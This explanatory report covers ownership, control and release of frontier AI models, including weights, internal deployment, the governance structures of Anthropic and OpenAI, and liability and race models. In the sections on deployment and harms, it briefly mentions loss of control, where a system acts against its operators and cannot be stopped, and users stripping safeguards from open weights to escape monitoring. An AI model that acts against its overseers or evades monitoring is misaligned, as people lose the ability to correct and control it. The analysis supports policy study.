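# Who Owns, Controls and May Deploy Powerful AI Systems: Questions of Safety and Security

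## What do ownership, access and deployment mean for an AI system?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies develop nearly all of them and decide who may use them and on what terms. They release some of the strongest only to selected customers, or keep them for their own staff. Governments increasingly want a say in these decisions, largely because a model that writes good software or helps with biology research can also help someone break into a network or plan an attack with a pathogen. The resulting disputes involve company law, property law, computer security and export regulation, and many depend on what an AI model physically is.

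### Models, weights and services

The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. The learned strengths are the model's weights, which are stored in a file of billions of numbers. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) give an example of an entry which, in plain words, might state that matrix 5 in layer 3 holds 0.1, 1.2 and so on.

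Whoever has a copy of that file and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file costs little. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights on rented chips, points out that a competitor with a stolen copy could serve the model to customers at negligible extra cost.

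A model is only one part of the AI system people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Some safeguards against harmful use are in the model's weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

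With a closed model, the weights stay on machines that the developer or its hosting company runs. Outsiders send requests over the internet, either through a finished application or through an API, which lets a customer's own software connect to the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, or train it a little further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Posting the weights does not make a model open source in the usual sense; Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and without the training code. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for business users, describes licences that limit commercial use or forbid using the model to train a competing model.

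### What an owner of weights can do

People usually use the word "ownership" to cover several powers at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership*, following the jurist A. M. Honoré, describes the owner's position as a bundle of rights that varies from case to case: to use the thing, keep others from using it, license it, and transfer it. Some philosophers reject this picture and hold that property is a single relation between a person and a thing. One version of this objection is that dividing property into separate rights hides why it matters to a free society. The bundle is the better description of model weights, whether or not it is right for land or cars, because different parties hold different powers over the weights.

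Running a model means having it process requests on a computer. Copying it means making another file that works just as well. Altering it includes further training, such as training that removes its refusals. Excluding means preventing other people from doing any of these things, and withdrawing means ending a use they already have. Selling can mean selling the weights, the company that holds them or, usually, metered access. A customer who pays for access gets a limited ability to run the model and generally nothing else.

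The legal basis for excluding others from an AI system is weaker than one might expect for something so valuable. In the United States, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a lawyers' practice guide, no single intellectual property right covers an AI system, and weights are protected as trade secrets. Copyright probably does not protect weights, Henderson and Lemley argue, because a largely automated process sets them, so they lack the human authorship that copyright requires, and because they are functional, like a procedure. A commentary on EU law, Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, raises similar doubts about copyright but suggests that the special right EU law grants to makers of databases might apply instead.

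So the power to exclude others depends mainly on keeping the file secret. Contracts add some protection, but less than developers' terms of use suggest. Henderson and Lemley note that these terms bind at most the people who deal with the company; someone who finds a model's outputs on a public website and trains a rival on them has not agreed to the terms. Such training is a form of distillation, which transfers some of a model's abilities without its weights. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, although developers did suspend accounts. Meta sent takedown notices against unofficial copies of Llama but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested the notices.

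### Who holds the powers

For a closed model, these powers are divided among several parties. The table shows the usual division, but actual companies depart from it, some considerably, by using trusts, foundations or special classes of shares.

| Party | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Elect directors, if their shares carry votes; sell their stake | Operate the model, or order a shutdown directly |
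| Directors | Set release policy, replace the chief executive, approve a sale | Carry out any of it without staff |
| Staff with access | Run, alter, copy or switch off the model | Do so against instructions without breaching their duties |
| Cloud host | Stop the machines on which the model runs | Use or copy the weights beyond what its contract allows |
| Business customer | Build products on the model, sometimes fine-tune it, set stricter rules for its own users | Get the file, or keep the service going if the developer ends it |
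| End user | Send requests; leave | Change the rules, or stop anyone else's use |
| State | Forbid, delay or compel within its legal powers; buy access | Run the model, or shut it down, unless someone who controls the machines obeys |

In the upper rows, some people have the authority to act and others have the practical ability. A board can vote to pull a model, but an engineer has to carry out the decision and could also copy the file without a vote. The cloud host likewise has practical ability without authority. *CloakLM* describes companies serving their models from rented chips in shared data centres across many locations, so a developer's most valuable asset may be deployed entirely on other people's hardware.

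In property theory, a state can restrict how owners use their property without owning it itself. A driver still owns her car when the law limits her speed, and the owner of a historic building still owns it when the law forbids her to demolish it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if public agencies controlled enough of the decisions about the building, people would start to see the nominal owner as a steward of society's choices. Likewise, a government that can block one model release has not nationalised the developer. But if it approved every customer and every new version, it would hold most of the powers that make up ownership, even if it owned no shares in the company.

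### One set of weights, three deployments

Deployment means making a model available for use, and it is external when people outside the organisation that developed the model can use it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They distinguish this from development because a system in internal deployment is already doing useful work.

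Suppose a company called Tarn has trained one model and uses the same weights in three ways. Anyone with an email address can use the public app, where a classifier blocks requests for help with hacking. Security teams at hospitals and banks, whose identity Tarn has checked, get a service with a looser classifier so that they can look for security flaws in their own networks. Tarn's researchers use a research tool that has no classifier and can read the company's code, run experiments and start new training runs.

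Tarn's engineers can close the public app to everyone or block a single abusive account. Tarn's cloud host can also take the app down by stopping the servers. A shop that has built its help desk on Tarn's API can shut down only that help desk. With the vetted service, Tarn can cut off one bank by cancelling its credentials while the hospitals keep their access. A government might order Tarn to drop foreign customers, but the bank can only stop using the service itself.

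Tarn's staff can turn off the research tool, and so can the host if the chips are rented. A government with the right legal powers could also order it off, but only if it knew the tool existed. Kwon and Casper observe that a system inside a company doesn't draw the user complaints, press coverage and scrutiny from researchers and competitors that a product on the market does. An order to take the model off the market would also leave the research tool running, since the tool was never on the market. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that many existing and proposed laws use separate terms for market release and internal use, such as "placing on the market" and "putting into use". Whether and how far the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment remains an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

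(The example simplifies one thing. Real developers often use what Kwon and Casper call "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request. These come from the same underlying model, but their training differs, so the weights may differ somewhat from the public ones.)

Now Tarn publishes the weights. It can still close the public app, but that would end only its own copy of the service. The published file contains the trained-in refusals but not the classifier, and anyone with the skill can train the refusals away. The vetted service loses most of its purpose, because people Tarn would have turned down can download the model instead. The research tool carries on as before, and rivals with enough chips can build their own around the same model, though without Tarn's code and data.

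Customers benefit, since a hospital, for example, can keep patient records on its own machines and go on using a version it depends on after Tarn has stopped supporting it. The government, however, no longer has a single company to which it can address an order. Bengio and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face, where developers post models for download, can remove a file, and that this deters casual wrongdoers, though a determined one will find a copy elsewhere. Tarn can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for releasing such models in tiers, says there is "no undo button". Every step before public weights, on the range from internal use to full openness, leaves the developer some power to withdraw the model. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats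 public weights as the critical boundary on that range.

### Misuse, loss of control and concentrated power

People who argue over these arrangements mainly worry about three harms. Misuse is harm that a user causes on purpose with the model's help, such as fraud, a cyberattack or, at the extreme, a biological weapon. Loss of control means that the system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. Concentration of power means that a company or government that controls the system gains an advantage over everyone else that the usual checks no longer contain. The 2026 Safety Report has chapters on the first two harms but not on the third, and concern about concentration of power rests more on argument than on recorded incidents.

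Wider access raises the risk of misuse. Suppose one person in a million would seriously try to use Tarn's model for mass harm. The 200 vetted security staff almost certainly include no such person, but the 50 million users of the public app would include about 50. Tarn's filters and account bans hinder those people, and Tarn may notice their attempts. If Tarn publishes the model's weights, neither safeguard applies to anyone running a private copy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) grants that open weights have clear benefits, including for safety research, but concludes that releasing a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. It argues that users can fine-tune such a model on dangerous data, strip its safeguards, escape monitoring and later improve it beyond what the developer tested.

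Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes money and expertise, so for those models the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) attributes the danger mainly to well-resourced actors. Few of the 50 could afford the hardware, although cheaper computing or a smaller distilled version would lower that barrier.

But publishing the weights mostly reduces the concentration of power. While the weights are closed, Tarn decides which hospital is trustworthy, which country gets the vetted service and what its own researchers may do with the unfiltered model. That last choice may matter most, since companies can use internal systems to build the next generation of models. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment. Publication lets other people use the model without Tarn's permission. Bengio and colleagues stress what this means for poorly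 funded researchers and for speakers of minority languages, who could never pay for a leading model of their own. It does not make everyone equal, because it does not change who has the chips. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found that open release could either raise or lower market concentration, depending among other things on how far apart the competitors are. For example, a rich company that gives a model away may ruin a smaller one that has to charge for its own.

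Loss of control does not clearly fit either pattern. Tarn's research tool is worrying even though very few people can use it, because a system that can change code and launch training runs can do damage that no single check would catch. Publishing the weights lets outsiders look for dangerous flaws in the model, but if they find one, nobody can switch off all the copies.

The conflict between openness and preventing misuse is mild for a weak model, because misusing it adds little harm. Stronger models are often judged by their marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's frontier closed model on questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats. *Toward a Threat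 Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that leading open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. On this measure, the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss-120b was small. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptably small risk, can add up to a large one.

Vetted access may well solve the problem of misuse, as long as the weights stay secret. It does much less to address concentrated power, because whoever does the vetting decides who can use the system.

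## Who owns the leading developers, and who can stop a release?

Directors set release policy and can replace the chief executive, so anyone outside management who wants to stop a release usually needs the support of a majority of the board. The leading developers divide the right to elect directors in different ways, and at most of them ordinary investors can't elect a majority however many shares they buy.

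Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Anthropic's purpose in its 2021 charter was to develop advanced AI for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity. Willison (2026) found that later versions, up to 2024, refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead. This legal form mostly lets directors put safety ahead of profit, and does less to require it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balanced these interests, so people harmed by a model can't bring that claim. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

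### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic went public on Nasdaq in November 2026 at $83 a share. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the company expects to keep about $117 billion from that offering and a private sale to suppliers. The public bought Class A stock, one of five classes that NDTV Profit describes, citing the company's registration statement.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
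|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; founders also hold some | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors; generally no other vote | None |
| E | Employees other than those co-founders | Limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

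General votes cover matters put to all stockholders, such as shareholder proposals and the election of the other three directors. A fund with 20% of the Class A votes would have 9.98% of the general votes (20% of Class A's 49.9%) and no say over the Trust's four directors. Even if the fund persuaded every other Class A holder to join it, they would lose by 49.9 to 50.1. Those holders include the founders, who have roughly 240 million Class A shares each, counting options and stock awards, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic warns buyers in the prospectus that they cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote", Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports.

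Founder LLC owns the single Class F share. Its seven members are Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and five other co-founders. Each member has one vote on how to cast the share, so any four can decide most general votes, although some decisions need a higher threshold. Issuing more Class A stock doesn't dilute the founders' voting power, because their share counts for 50.1% in any vote. If they can't reach a majority, the LLC generally splits its vote in proportion to the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The fund in the example would then have its full 20% of the vote, from its own 9.98 points and a fifth of the founders' 50.1. Such deadlocks should be rare, because seven people voting yes or no always produce a majority, so a member would have to abstain or leave.

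The founders' majority was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's reading of seven drafts, reports that the first draft had no founder share and left control with the Trust. The founders' share has no expiry date, but it can end, chiefly if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic would then take the share back without payment after a further 450 days, so the whole process would last about a year and a half. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*, relaying a September report, adds that three founders must each keep a minimum number of shares. If only three members remained in the LLC, two of them could presumably cast 50.1% of the general votes.

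Anthropic defends this arrangement by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A company that expects to turn down profitable opportunities for the sake of safety has reason to keep impatient investors from replacing its leaders. Anthropic warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests even in the long term. But the same votes would also protect the founders if they gave up on the mission, and the Trust would then have to act.

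### What the Trust can and cannot do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It has five positions, one of which was vacant at the time of the final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Before making an appointment, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, according to Zinner. Nasdaq normally requires every director on such a committee to be independent, but it exempts companies that a dominant holder controls. According to a Reuters story on the news site KSL, Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The founders will therefore hear about a new trustee in advance, although this gives them much less power than a right to refuse the appointment would.

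The Trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei. The directors it appoints can, because they hold four of the seven seats. If they decline, the Trust can replace them with people who might, but the new directors would owe their duties to the company, and the Trust couldn't simply instruct them.

The same goes for a release. If the trustees learn on a Monday that Anthropic will release a model on Friday, and they think it unsafe, they can't forbid the release. They can call their directors and argue against it. If the directors disagree, the trustees can remove them and elect others, who can then call a board meeting and vote to halt the release. The power to replace directors gives the trustees strong influence over a year, but probably little in the four days before this release.

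The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members, according to Reuters, are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. The committee can veto a release only if the board or the charter gives it that power. Unless directors step in, Amodei and the staff who report to him decide what to release.

The trustees might also fail to recognise an unsafe release. Anthropic intends the Trust to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the public draft of the prospectus, Mowshowitz writes that the Trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The criticism has some force, because the Trust mainly chooses directors, and someone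 can judge directors well without knowing whether a test of a model's cyber abilities was adequate. The Trust could partly make up for this by electing directors who can assess such tests.

### Ways around the Trust

Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, this may be the most important fact about Anthropic's structure, and some evidence supports him. The employees' Class E stock has votes on limited matters and no economic value, which would make little sense unless Anthropic wanted employees to decide some particular kind of question. stol.it's *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit*, a German-language report from September, described a plan to give employees a deciding vote on certain questions. Anthropic also disclosed, when it first explained the Trust in 2023, that a large enough supermajority of stockholders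 could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

All of this is consistent with Mowshowitz's reading but doesn't prove it. The share classes alone don't show which decisions the two groups could reverse or how large a majority of employees they would need. If they could amend the Trust's rights after a long process, that would be a modest safeguard against rogue trustees, but if they could reinstate a dismissed chief executive, the Trust could do little more than cause delay.

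The Trust's share can also lapse. The filing allows this, Anthropic says, to keep flexibility if circumstances change. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose, but the Trust would no longer choose who interprets that purpose. If the Class T share disappeared while the Class F share survived, general votes would presumably fill all seven seats, and the founders would win them.

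If the founders' share goes first, the Trust keeps its four seats and Class A holders elect the rest. The board then divides into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms, so an investor who bought up Class A stock would need several annual meetings to replace the directors elected by Class A holders. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to resist hostile takeovers, but at Anthropic they would also slow down investors who thought the company had become careless.

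### OpenAI before and after November 2023

Until 2025, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary and had no duty to increase profits for investors. In November 2023 the board used its full legal authority to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom nearly everyone else wanted to keep. The board said it had lost confidence in him, and Fortune (2026) attributes the decision partly to reported safety concerns.

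The board had the votes and the legal right to fire Altman. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the supplier of its computers, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them held equity in the company, then worth more than $80 billion, which would have lost much of its value if OpenAI had collapsed. Venture capital firms also pressed for Altman's return. He was back within five days, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

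Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's nonprofit board, and the employees had no vote on who led the company. Together, though, they could move the company's staff elsewhere, and the directors could not have run OpenAI without the staff. The board could have let the staff leave, and on one view of its mission perhaps it should have. But much of the team would then have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority over it.

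Jesse Fried, a law professor, has long worried about the opposite problem. He told Fortune that Unilever had made an "ill-considered arrangement" with the independent board of its ice-cream subsidiary Ben & Jerry's, whose members could harm Unilever as much as they liked and were hard to remove. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure to this one. The comparison fits their governing documents, but OpenAI's independent directors proved very easy to remove because the company, unlike Ben & Jerry's, depended on a few hundred people whom any rival would have hired.

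Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that weekend that the same thing could not happen at his company. Anthropic's structure was indeed different, but its employees also hold stock, its founders lead its work, and Amazon and Google supply its computing power. If directors elected by the Trust dismissed Dario Amodei against the wishes of the other founders and most of the staff, they would face much the same coalition that backed Altman. On Mowshowitz's reading, that coalition could now prevail by legal means as well as practical pressure.

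OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 on terms it had negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft took about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a separate right to appoint and remove its directors, which it keeps even if new share sales shrink its stake.

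Under the 2025 terms, the Foundation also kept a safety and security committee with explicit power to require the company to take precautions, up to halting a release, even when a model has passed the company's own thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. For trustees who learn of a release only days in advance, the power to halt it would be far more useful than the right to replace directors.

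Its weakness is that the two boards overlap. When the terms took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the committee and could attend the company's board meetings as an observer. The terms called for the Foundation to have a second director without a seat on the company's board within a year. Someone who approved a product plan as a company director might well find it awkward to block the product as a Foundation director.

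OpenAI has a kind of outside overseer that Anthropic lacks. State attorneys general supervise charities, so one can go to court if the Foundation neglects its purpose. Before Anthropic's listing, its trust agreement left enforcement to the company itself and to groups of stockholders with large, long-held stakes, who are the people the Trust exists to restrain.

No corporate document settles what would happen if OpenAI's committee ordered a halt and Altman, the staff and the investors all objected. The committee has one advantage over the 2023 board, in that it can stop a model without dismissing anyone. Employees seem less likely to threaten to resign over a two-month delay than over the loss of their chief executive.

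### Suppliers as shareholders

Microsoft's role in 2023 shows why a supplier's shares and its contracts should be considered separately. Zinner, citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic's suppliers Amazon and Google hold 14.6% and 13.4% of its stock, before a small dilution from extra shares. In the private sale alongside the listing, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC together bought $26 billion of stock. Their new shares are all Class N, which carries no general vote. However, if a supplier sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally convert to Class A, and the buyer can vote them.

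A supplier that invests in a developer gains, first, a customer with money to spend. Google paid about $10 billion for new shares in Anthropic, which intends to use the proceeds partly for computing, some of which it gets from Google. Google had already promised Anthropic up to $20 billion of further financing, subject to conditions, and the purchase cut that promise to $10 billion. Google therefore brought forward money it might have had to provide anyway. Similarly, AMD bought $2.5 billion of Anthropic stock, which counts towards the $5 billion it had agreed to invest as Anthropic put AMD's chips into use.

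Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money for some of the payments, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose sales, have to cover the debt it guaranteed, and see its Anthropic stock fall in value. If Anthropic does well, the stock gives Broadcom a share of the profits.

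Owning stock in a customer might make a supplier bargain less hard, but the effect is small at these percentages. If Google raised Anthropic's bill by $100 million, it would collect the full amount and lose about $13.4 million through its stake, leaving taxes aside. If Anthropic holds back a model for safety reasons, a supplier that is also a shareholder loses both revenue from the computing that customers would have used and value on its shares.

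That gives suppliers a motive to press for releases, and their contracts give them some means. Zinner notes that suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing, which deliveries unlock payments, and what happens if rent goes unpaid, but adds that this doesn't show any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure. Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, come to roughly $900 billion, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic needs revenue to meet them, whether or not Google or Broadcom applies pressure.

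A supplier can have leverage over a developer without owning shares in it. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. SpaceX also owns xAI, a competing developer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Anthropic has limited this risk by buying from several suppliers. Its funding statement on the website of GIC, one of its investors, lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. Losing SpaceX would slow Anthropic down, but it would be much worse to lose Amazon, its main cloud provider.

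### Founders in charge

The other large American developers have simpler arrangements, in which one or two founders hold most of the votes. Alphabet, which owns Google, has a class of shares with ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of these and had just over half of all votes in 2025. Sundar Pichai is chief executive, but Page and Brin could replace the board if it failed to dismiss him or to stop a release of the company's Gemini models.

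Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and board chair, and he held about 60% of shareholder votes in 2025. Directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then vote to replace them. The Legal 500 reports that a change to Meta's share structure, meant to preserve his control, was challenged in a Delaware court in autumn 2026. Meta is also an example of what shareholders can achieve on safety under a founder's control. Activists raised the protection of children at its annual meetings for years, and Meta resisted them. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety.

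xAI no longer has independent shareholders of its own, since it belongs to SpaceX, whose stock market listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. An investor who objects to a release of xAI's Grok model would have to win a vote at a rocket company, against Musk. Anthropic spreads the equivalent power over seven people, which makes a single person's whim less dangerous. But the seven have worked together for years and may not disagree often.

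Anthropic's Trust has no counterpart at these companies, but the New York Times has one. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also names the newspaper as a model. A family trust at the Times holds shares that elect about 70% of the company's directors, and public investors elect the rest. The trust protects the paper's independence for a family with a large financial stake in it. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, so they have less reason to favour profit but also less to lose personally if they do the job badly.

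Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, held a controlling interest in the company as of 2025. He also co-founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it. DeepSeek has had neither a trust nor public shareholders, and under company law Liang could decide on a release more or less alone, subject to the Chinese state's powers. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so no one, including Liang, can withdraw them after release.

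## Does ownership change how safely AI is built and released?

A company's owners collect the profits from a release, but if it causes a disaster, they can lose no more than the company's value, and other people bear the rest of the harm. A well-informed company may therefore profit from releasing a model that does more expected harm than good, while an owner with different aims might hold the same model back. It is much harder to establish whether real owners differ in this way.

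### What a company stands to lose

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because winning a court judgment does little for victims if the defendant can't pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million. The utility may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

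Let B be a developer's profit from releasing a model, p the chance that the release causes serious harm, L the size of that harm and W the developer's assets. If the developer cares only about money and the law makes it pay for any harm it causes, it releases the model when B > p × min(L, W), where min(L, W) is the smaller of L and W.

Suppose B is $3 billion, p is 1%, L is $500 billion and W is $100 billion. The developer expects to lose 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so the release leaves it $2 billion ahead. Society expects to lose 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, which is $2 billion more than the developer's profit. (Customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. If this model were worth another $2.5 billion to them, society would come out slightly ahead, and the release would be justified.)

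If the owner also cares about the $400 billion of harm beyond its assets, and gives each dollar of it a weight between 0 and 1, its expected cost becomes $1 billion plus the weight times $4 billion. This exceeds the $3 billion gain from release only if the weight is above one half. Even an unusually considerate owner, who gave strangers' losses a weight of 0.4, would therefore still release the model.

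In general, the weight has to exceed (B/p − W)/(L − W). If the possible harm were $5 trillion, a weight of about 4% would be enough, so even slight concern for others should deter an owner who estimates p correctly from risking the largest disasters. An owner who mistakenly put p at 0.1% would need a weight of about 59%. An owner who cares about others but underestimates the risk can therefore make the same decision as a selfish owner who estimates it correctly, and outsiders may not be able to tell which kind of owner runs a company.

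A trust, a foundation or a founder may give more weight to other people's losses than ordinary investors do. Owners also differ in how much they can lose. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm however careful it was. In Shavell's model, a company with few enough assets takes no care under this rule, and care then increases with assets. Anthropic would have been worth about $1.02 trillion at $78 a share, the top of an early price range, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If a disaster destroyed the company, shareholders would lose that sum, which is more than the $500 billion of harm in the example. Limited liability should therefore distort the decisions of a small developer more than those of Anthropic or Alphabet, unless the harm runs into trillions.

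An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds fail in the worst cases. They depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, which is impossible if a catastrophe kills most of the people who would be owed compensation.

The legal rule matters too. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. Suppose a round of testing costs $1.5 billion and cuts the chance of harm from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, testing would save our developer only $1 billion in expected payments, so it would skip the tests. Under negligence, it would test, because skipping the tests would expose it to $2 billion in expected payments and testing would remove its liability. But it would then pay nothing towards the remaining 1% risk, so it would release the model as long as the profit covered the cost of testing.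 Negligence rules are therefore better at making companies careful than at making them hold back a product that is dangerous even with good care.

Full insurance would in principle close the gap, since a fair premium would be $5 billion and the developer would keep the model in-house. But CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic told investors even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shavell also found that compulsory insurance can make companies less careful when insurers can't observe their precautions. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that requiring firms to hold large assets can shut out small ones whose activities would have been worthwhile.

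### Competition between developers

The discussion so far has assumed a developer with no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

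Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it on average. But in 1/n of cases the team would have won anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so every team chooses that level. If the formula gives more than 1, they all take full precautions.

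Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when each knows every team's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2, which means the most capable team possible gains twice as much from its capability as it could from dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If each team knows everyone's |
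|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely here. So does more knowledge about rivals, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut its safety level. These patterns have exceptions. For instance, when capability matters greatly and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

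The model has no limited liability, so every team suffers the full disaster, yet teams still cut corners. Making owners care about harm to others may therefore not be enough while they are racing. An owner who didn't mind which team succeeded would help, since every team in the model takes full precautions when enmity is zero. A strong sense of mission could easily have the opposite effect. Founders who think their rivals are reckless have reason to see a rival's victory as close to a disaster, and so to race harder than a company that only wanted market share.

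Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, such as assuming that all teams are equally hostile to each other and that development doesn't happen step by step. The model also has no customers, courts or regulators, and the race has a single finish line. Real developers release models every few months, which lets them learn from small accidents and respond to each other's restraint. Precautions also don't always put a company at a commercial disadvantage, because a bank may pay more for a model that reliably follows instructions. So the table's percentages are not a forecast for AI, though the pressures they illustrate are plausible.

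### What the developers have done

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer giving up a promise and blaming competition. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that it "wouldn’t actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, Futurism reports. Firstpost relays a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

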